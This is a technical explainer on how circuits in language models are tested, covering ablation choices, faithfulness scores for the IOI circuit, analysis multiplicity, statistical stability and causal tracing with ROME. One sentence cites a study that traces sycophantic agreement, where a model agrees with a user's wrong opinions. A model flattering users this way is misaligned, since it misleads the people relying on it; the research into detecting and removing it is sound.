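The 87% faithfulness score for the IOI circuit came from one version of the test. In 2024, Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Some versions gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Others gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

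### Six choices in testing a circuit

Miller and colleagues describe a test by six choices:

| Choice | Main options | Original test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or features | Attention heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | Treat all positions alike, or keep a head only at the positions the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
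| Direction | Damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | Ablate or restore the circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

A node is a component's whole output, which may travel along several edges. Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, and the circuit includes all three heads but only the edge from A to B. A node test leaves A's output unchanged, so C still receives it, whereas an edge test replaces the signal from A to C. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but measured its faithfulness by ablating nodes. Path tests are even stricter, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left them out.

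Direction and set combine into four tests, each with its own prediction:

| Starting run | What the researcher replaces | Prediction if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted activations | The model fails |
| Clean | Everything else, with corrupted activations | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean activations | The model succeeds again |
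| Corrupted | Everything else, with clean activations | The model still fails |

Researchers use both the second and third tests to measure faithfulness, but the third is more lenient because the stored clean activations can already contain information from outside the circuit, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

### Scores for the IOI circuit

Each of these changes moved the IOI circuit's score in a consistent direction:

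| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

The difference between resample and mean ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The version that ablates edges and keeps the specified token positions is the closest match to the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. The most troubling result was its median score, which was well over 100%.

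For mean ablation, Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven three-name prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score kept rising as they added more prompts. One likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names, which can interfere with the circuit.

Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single set of choices. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little between prompts, because otherwise very high and very low scores may cancel out in the average.

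### Two ways to average the same results

Even with identical runs, the score depends on when the researcher takes the average. Suppose there are two prompts with these logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score on the real IOI data.

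Averaging percentages gives every prompt equal weight, so a prompt on which the model gives the two names nearly equal logits can dominate the result. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's avoids this problem but lets errors cancel. In the example, the circuit's logit difference is 1 too low on the first prompt and 0.5 too high on the second. Its average absolute error is 0.75, a third of the model's average logit difference, but the score of 89% suggests a much closer match.

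Researchers still divide the circuit's average result by the full model's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) first subtracts the fully ablated model's result from both.

### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues also compared ablations on models whose workings are known, because the compiler Tracr built them from short programs. One program computes, at each position in a list, the proportion of items so far that are the letter x. For the list y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

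One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head. It carries both the identity and the position of each item, but the model uses only the position. Whether this edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

- **Zero ablation** removes the position information, so the model fails without the edge and the circuit must include it.
- **Resample ablation** inserts the edge's signal from another list. The third item has the same position signal in every list, so nothing that the model uses has changed and the circuit can leave the edge out.

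The paper that introduced the search method ACDC counted this edge as part of the correct circuit. But ACDC and the two other methods tested in the paper used resample ablation or an approximation of it, so all three appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to the one that resample ablation requires, and adapted the two other methods to work on edges instead of nodes. All three methods could then recover the circuit perfectly.

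Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For IOI, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model chooses between the two names. The best circuit therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the set of prompts.

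This also affects benchmarks. A search method can score badly because it makes mistakes, or because the reference circuit comes from a different kind of ablation.

### The corrupted prompt and the metric

Zhang and Nanda had already found similar sensitivity in 2023, when they looked for important components by patching clean activations into corrupted runs. On the IOI task, changing the repeated name revealed only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead changed the first two names in the sentence, almost every version of the method found all three. They suggest that changing the repeated name traces how the model works out which name to output, whereas changing the first two names traces where it processes the names.

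Measuring effects by probability can hide components that lower the right answer's score. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name, the right name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which meant a fall of at least 0.027. Negative Name Mover 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022 and went undetected. With three unrelated names, the right name's probability was about 0.0005, and neither Negative Name Mover was detectable. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference because it has no lower bound and still revealed both heads.

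The behavior of the Name Movers is evidence that random noise in the input disrupts normal processing. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they attended to the two names about equally (0.26 and 0.21). The S-Inhibition Heads normally guide the Name Movers. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the whole logit difference after a word swap but only 49% of it after noise.

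Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results based on noise are illusory. They tested only restoration, so their results do not show how the same choices affect tests that damage a clean run.

### Deleting information and supplying false information

Ablating a component is meant to show how the model performs without that component's information, but the replacement value may also feed misleading information to the rest of the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing".

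They give the example of a model that chooses between two answers using a single component. Without the component's information, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from its original output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite. Both results count as damage from ablation, but only the first measures the effect of losing the component's information.

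In another test, Miller and colleagues found the same difference in a trained model, which had to name an athlete's sport out of three possibilities. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample-ablating it gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The published circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues point out that this does not refute the original study, which aimed only to find where the model recalls the sport.

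To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(model with the component set to a, full model)

Gradient descent searches for the constant replacement with the lowest average loss, starting from the component's mean activation. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's loss is an average over the losses of constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

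For single heads and MLP layers on the IOI task, they compared this optimal ablation with the usual types. They also checked how similarly each type ranked the components to patching from a matched three-name prompt:

| Type of ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this type's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with matched patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.83 |
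| Resample | 17.7% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

Li and Janson attribute all the extra loss from the usual types of ablation to spoofing, in which the ablated component passes misleading information to the rest of the model. If they are right, spoofing causes about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation for a typical component. Their own method does not eliminate spoofing, since there may be no constant value that is neutral for the model.

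They also argue that optimal ablation scores circuits better. Under the other types of ablation, automated searches found circuits with fewer edges than the published IOI circuit and 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, so the published circuit looked close to the best possible. This result supports optimal ablation only if the published circuit is right, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

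The optimised constant may also activate a mechanism the model does not normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think such mechanisms are unlikely in complex tasks, because they would waste the model's capacity. The experiments with planted pathways show that optimised interventions can activate such mechanisms where they exist.

Some of the damage from an ablation may not depend on what information it removes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compares mean ablation of a block in an image classifier with a control that shuffles the same change across the block's output channels. The shuffled change has the same size and location but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two did almost equal damage, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to +0.016 percentage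 points of accuracy. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control, so the comparison can detect a block's contribution. The MambaVision result is partly due to each block mattering little by itself, since removing one lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average.

### When a disagreement is an error

A low score counts against a circuit when the test matches the claim made about that circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges if the circuit was defined by edges, and testing at particular token positions if it was defined at particular positions. By this standard, the IOI circuit's median of well over 100% is a real mismatch with the model.

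The published circuit for completing Python function descriptions has a similar problem. It specifies token positions, but the original test did not use them. When Miller and colleagues used them, the scores fell substantially, which suggests that the circuit's heads are important at positions the circuit leaves out.

Zero and mean ablation can give different results without either being wrong. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation to measure how a model's benchmark results change when a group of heads is switched off. It leaves other kinds of ablation to address the more precise question of what the heads contribute. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly uses patching to find heads that carry a user's stated opinion, and zero ablation to test whether removing those heads reduces agreement with wrong opinions without lowering accuracy too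 much.

If no replacement value fixes a mismatch, the circuit is probably missing something. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For the IOI circuit, large gaps remained even with optimal ablation. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit raised its agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%.

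Later work also shows that the choice of ablation does not always matter. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits made of heads and MLP layers from five language models on six tasks. The drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a group of heads made it go back to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt.

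Both of those experiments removed the selected components and left the rest of the model running. A faithfulness test keeps the selected components and replaces the rest, which may be nearly the whole model, so the replacement values have much more influence. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. It found circuits using activations from corrupted prompts, then retested some with mean ablation. On the Python task, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in two models but was still 0.92 for one in a third. Circuits that stayed accurate when the ablation changed generally kept most of the model's edges.

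The choice between ablating nodes and edges can be just as important. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits in models with at least 410 million parameters kept 35–90% accuracy when zero ablation replaced whole outputs, but at most 0.5% when it replaced individual edges. Under resample ablation, circuits worked slightly better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. This advantage disappeared under zero and mean ablation, so it was not good evidence that the circuits were specialised.

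### Reporting several settings

Researchers now often repeat a test with a second type of ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), for example, uses mean ablation for its main results and zero ablation as a check. Under zero ablation, one set of heads preserved the behaviour well on its own, but removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit.

Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking of backup heads with resampled and random values as well as zeros and means. Their ranking outperformed the ordinary ablation ranking by a wide margin every time, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on one replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* uses one ablation convention throughout its main comparisons and does not claim that its circuits would work under others.

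Some studies report ablation and patching results separately. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) changed how many times two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured how Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words shifted. For one ordering of the symbols, ablating a single head removed 91% of the shift, and patching that head reproduced it with a score of 97%. For another ordering, 12 heads scored only 66% for ablation and 76% for patching. The paper also reports each direction of patching separately, since an average can hide a weak result in one direction.

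Seth and colleagues built a library that reports six kinds of check on a circuit. They cite Miller and colleagues as evidence that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Miller and colleagues showed that changing the ablation changes the scores of fixed circuits and can change which circuit is correct, but they did not report such a reversal. Mueller and colleagues include optimal ablation among the sources of replacement values for circuit searches, so different values can be compared within one benchmark.

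Testing a circuit with more ablation settings does not replace comparing it with random components. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) selected five heads in GPT-2 small on one set of prompts and ablated them on another. Their average effect was larger than that of nearly all of 1,000 random sets of heads, including sets matched by layer. But the evidence that these heads were specific to the task was not robust.

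A circuit can also score better because the test is easier. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits found with activation patching were unsatisfying on inspection. The researchers therefore chose mean ablation, and they acknowledge that their circuits still fall short of the stricter standard of causal scrubbing.

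## Circuit discovery repeated with different analysis choices

The settings that change a fixed circuit's score can also change which circuit a search finds. Two researchers studying the same behaviour in the same model could therefore both make reasonable choices and still publish different circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often their conclusions would differ.

### Thousands of analyses of one task

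The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including an account of the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would file compatible accounts.

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task and preregistered a grid of options for seven analysis choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the prompt variant, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations.

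No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of the 15,840 analyses (52%), which left 7,561 with a result. The share without a circuit ranged from 0.3% to 78% depending on the metric, so one metric, comprehensiveness, was used in a quarter of all analyses but in 52% of those that produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the documentation. The statement gives the layers where the circuit is concentrated (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible combinations. The most common was "early layers, distributed" (41% of the analyses), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28%).

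### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. Suppose three of five analysts attribute a behaviour to early layers and two attribute it to late layers. There are ten pairs of analysts, and six of them disagree, so the flip rate is 60%. In general:

flip rate = 1 − [sum over statements of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of analyses that lead to a given statement, and N is the total number of analyses. In the example, the value is 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

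Mahale also calculated the rate for random circuits of the same sizes:

| Analyses compared | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% | – |
| Same number of edges | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same number of edges, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Standardising the metric helped more than standardising any other choice on the grid, but controlling for circuit size made a much larger difference. When circuits of all sizes are pooled, discovered circuits look less consistent than random ones, but at a fixed size they are more consistent on average.

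The 27% figure averages very different cases. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and their flip rate was 45%. Another 27% of the circuits had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of all the edges in the model, and all of these led to the same statement. For sizes from 10 to 2,000 edges, flip rates ranged from 34% to 58%. The advantage over random circuits also holds only for circuits of up to 200 edges. Larger random circuits touch nearly every component, so most or all of them lead to the same statement.

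Mahale describes the two most common statements as contradictory. They conflict as summaries of the whole mechanism, but each could describe part of it. The published IOI circuit has Duplicate Token Heads in early layers and Name Movers in late ones, so a search that keeps only the early heads or only the late ones would produce one statement or the other. The flip rate therefore shows that the filed statements are unreliable, but not that the analysts found incompatible mechanisms.

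Mahale proposes filing a statement only if at least 80% to 95% of defensible analyses agree on it, depending on the regulator's tolerance. The most common IOI statement reached 41% agreement. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a preregistered replication on Pythia-160M.

### Different circuits that work equally well

Circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task, in which a sequence of unrelated words repeats and the model has to continue it. For example, the answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control set that followed the words' natural frequencies. They ran the search method ACDC three times for each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

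The circuits differed considerably. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. Overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The gap was small but statistically reliable, which might suggest that the model processes rare and common words with partly different circuits.

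Several tests of function pointed the other way:

- **Adding edges.** The researchers took the edges that appeared for only one set of words and added them to the core common to all five. The gain in accuracy on other sets was 81–97% as large as on the set the edges came from.
- **Repeating the search.** Only 1–2% of those set-specific edges appeared in all three runs. Yet circuits from one run were about as accurate on another run's prompts as on their own.
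- **Swapping activations.** In the four larger models, the researchers replaced activations at the final position with ones from a prompt in another band. The output followed the new prompt at least 94% of the time.

Some circuits transferred better than others. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the difference. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, they were not consistently larger, and the difference did not recur.

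The researchers also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms when a model has two. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests found differences in both structure and function.

### Why the two studies disagree

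Mahale considered the possibility that the IOI circuits were also interchangeable, and rejected it because they tended to answer different prompts correctly. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt was right or wrong in 60% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance, was only 0.015:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. But kappa can be near zero even when both circuits are highly accurate. If each circuit answers 95 of 100 prompts correctly and they fail on different prompts, they agree on 90% of prompts. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05.

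Many of Mahale's circuits were also far from excellent, with average accuracy ranging from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If an answer counts as correct when the right name scores higher than the wrong one, 51% is close to chance, and two circuits performing at chance will succeed on different prompts. The low kappa is therefore weak evidence that good circuits for the task compute different things.

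The agreement figures in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are not strong evidence either. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts. The circuits were 88–96% accurate on average, so they would agree on roughly 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The results from transferring edges and swapping activations are more convincing.

The studies also varied different things:

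| | Mahale | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Search objective, ablation, metric, threshold and other settings | Words in the prompts, with repeated searches |
| Circuit size | 10 to 10,000 edges | Set by one threshold per model |
| Main test of function | Agreement on individual prompts | Accuracy on other sets of words |
| Task | Choosing between two names | Copying a sequence |

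Both conclusions could be right, since circuits found with the same search settings may be interchangeable even if circuits found with very different settings are not. A direct comparison of the two studies would require repeating the transfer tests on IOI circuits that were found using different ablation methods and objectives but have similar size and accuracy.

Circuit size also affects the structural comparison. The median overlap between Mahale's circuits was only 0.04, but much of this apparent disagreement could come from comparing small circuits with large ones. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely within a 10,000-edge circuit has an overlap of 0.001.

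### One circuit for two tasks

The opposite error is also possible, because a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts that list the objects in several boxes and ask what one of the boxes contains. They ran EAP-IG on each task and on an equal mixture, keeping the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

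| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture was at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. The mixture circuit shared 28% of its edges with both single-task circuits, 15% with only the arithmetic circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 2% with neither. A researcher who saw only the high scores could wrongly conclude that the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks.

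A circuit found on one version of a task may also fail on another version of what researchers consider the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or changing the active voice to the passive, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

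A transfer counted as a failure whenever the loss of faithfulness exceeded sampling noise, so some failures could involve only small losses. Transfer that worked in only one direction could also mean that one variant needs only part of the other's circuit. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges appear important on each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since prompts that depend on similar edges could still involve different computations.

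### Variation between prompts

A search normally averages each edge's effect over a set of prompts, so the result depends partly on which prompts the researcher used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP, a gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

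More prompts make the average more precise:

standard error of the average = standard deviation / √(number of prompts)

Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.100 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the search keeps edges whose measured average is above 0.098. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, so the search would often drop the edge by chance. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0005, and the search would almost always keep it. The edge's effect would still vary from prompt to prompt, however many prompts are used. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* distinguishes this variation from instability in the search, because a circuit that is faithful on average can still match the model poorly on individual prompts.

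Méloux and colleagues measured how stable whole circuits are by repeating the EAP-IG search on 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets made by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they rephrased the prompts. Bootstrap samples should vary about as much as new datasets of the same size, so something other than ordinary sampling noise probably contributes to the difference.

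They suggest reporting the overlap between at least 100 bootstrap circuits and, tentatively, calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

Low overlap can also exaggerate how much circuits differ in function. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with 10 and 28 edges and an overlap of 0.086, but the circuits disagreed with the model at similar rates, on 20% and 19% of prompts. Because the circuits differ in size, their overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger one had contained every edge of the smaller one.

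More data cannot resolve disagreements caused by analysis settings. If one researcher uses mean ablation and another uses resampling, more data only gives each a more precise estimate of a different quantity. In Mahale's study, comparing only analyses that used the same random seed lowered the flip rate from 73.2% to 73.1%, so the selection of prompts had almost no effect on how often the statements flipped. More data also cannot distinguish between explanations that would pass the same tests even with unlimited prompts. Méloux and colleagues note that instability is consistent with this problem but does not prove it, because noise can also cause instability.

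### Errors in gradient approximations

Some errors require more computation, not more prompts. One is the error in EAP's gradient estimates when the output does not change in a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse this error for individual components. If M is the output score, a the original activation and δ the change made by the patch:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

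gradient estimate = gradient × δ

main error = ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Suppose M = a³, and the patch raises a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. The gradient at a = 1 is 3, so the first estimate is 3. Adding the second-order term, ½ × 6 × 1² = 3, raises the estimate to 6. Splitting the patch into two equal steps and correcting each one gives 6.75. In general, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

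Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching. They took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
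| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On IOI in Pythia-410M, a single correction increased the error because the patch was too large for the second-order formula. On factual recall, most of the error remained even after five steps.

Correcting the gradient estimate can change which heads a circuit includes. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. After correction, it ranked 12th.

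Researchers can also treat a large correction, relative to the gradient estimate, as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. In the example above, this ratio is 3/3 = 1, so the estimate is not trustworthy. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, 40% of all components were flagged, and only about a third of these had errors that large.

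The correction brings an estimate closer to the measured result of patching, but any problem with patching itself remains. Mueller and colleagues tested a model with a built-in IOI circuit and found that exact patching of individual edges recovered the circuit less well than EAP did.

### Tests against random circuits

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing how random circuits score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared published circuits with 100 random circuits at each of several sizes. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. Removing a published circuit also impaired the model more than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

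They then applied three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should score higher than the model about as often as the model scores higher than the circuit.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

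| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python function descriptions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit was minimal. Beating random circuits is therefore a much weaker result than matching the model or finding only the necessary edges. Each of the 75 copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also outperformed 100 random circuits, although many of the edges changed between searches.

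A circuit passes each of the three strict tests unless there is significant evidence against it, so a test with too few prompts could miss a real problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. With more prompts, the independence test could detect even a trivial relationship, so failing it does not show how much of the task remains outside the circuit.

Another kind of control keeps the component the same and randomises the change. Kousar and Zia, for instance, shuffled an ablation's changes across channels, so changes of 3, −1 and 2 to three channels might become −1, 2 and 3. For single blocks of MambaVision, the shuffled ablation did almost as much damage as the real one.

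Removing all the blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals, far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks. Testing single components against random controls can therefore miss information that several components carry together, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that what these blocks compute hardly matters.

### Confidence intervals that allow early stopping

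Researchers often check a result as samples come in and stop once it looks clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of samples in advance. Repeated checks give the interval more chances to miss the true value at some point, and researchers may stop because of a favourable fluctuation.

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity solves this with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with one guarantee for all of them:

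probability that every interval contains the true average ≥ 95%

The guarantee holds no matter how often the researcher checks or when they stop. It applies to scores between 0 and 1, averaged over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions.

The simplest interval that allows repeated checking is wider than a standard one. After 2,000 samples, it would extend 0.070 on either side of the estimate for such scores, compared with 0.030 for a standard interval. A more efficient version works like a series of fair bets against each possible value of the average. It rules out a value if the bets against it ever multiply the starting money by 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening if the value is correct. When scores vary little, this method rules out wrong values quickly. On IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, it reduced the margin from 0.070 to about 0.005.

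The method also allows researchers to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. It corrects the average by weighting each result:

weight = probability under the stated distribution / probability under the sampling method actually used

If an intervention should make up 10% of the tests but the researcher chooses it 50% of the time, each of its results gets a weight of 0.2. The researcher always draws some samples from the stated distribution so that no weight becomes too large.

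A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction, because one of them may look good by chance. Asiaee suggests dividing the 5% error probability by the number of circuits.

The result still depends on the chosen test. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, one simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. More samples would measure agreement more precisely at each setting, but would not show which setting is the right test of the explanation.

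An incomplete explanation can also get a certified score. Asiaee restored the clean activations of 3 to 13 attention heads in corrupted IOI runs. Restoring the 13-head circuit recovered an average of 97% of the lost logit difference, and 102 samples were enough to certify that the true average was at least 90%. Restoring only the three Name Movers recovered 96% and needed 110 samples for the same guarantee. The clean activations of those three heads already contain the result of earlier computation, so no number of samples would show how the model worked out which name to copy.

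## Whether causal tracing predicts where a model can be edited

The tests so far compare an intervention's result with those of other interventions or with the model's answers on more prompts. A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone change the model. If an analysis correctly locates a fact, editing the weights there should change the fact more effectively than editing elsewhere. Researchers have examined this most closely for causal tracing, a method for locating facts.

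### How causal tracing works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record the probability of "Seattle". Store every hidden state, which is the residual stream at one token after one layer.
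2. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one hidden state restored to its clean value, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Record how much of the probability returns, then do the same for every other token and layer.

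tracing effect = P(right answer, with the state restored) − P(right answer, noisy run)

This is a form of denoising, and the noise can push activations outside their usual range.

Across 1,000 factual prompts that the model normally answered correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

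Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention layers recovered only 1.6. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers detect the subject and add facts stored in the model about it, and that later attention layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

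If the MLPs that causal tracing identifies store a fact, changing the weights of one of them should change the fact the model recalls. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) was developed to test this. It treats an MLP's second weight matrix W as a lookup table, in which a key k identifies the subject and Wk gives its properties. ROME searches for a value v that makes the model produce the new answer, then changes W so that Wk = v while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

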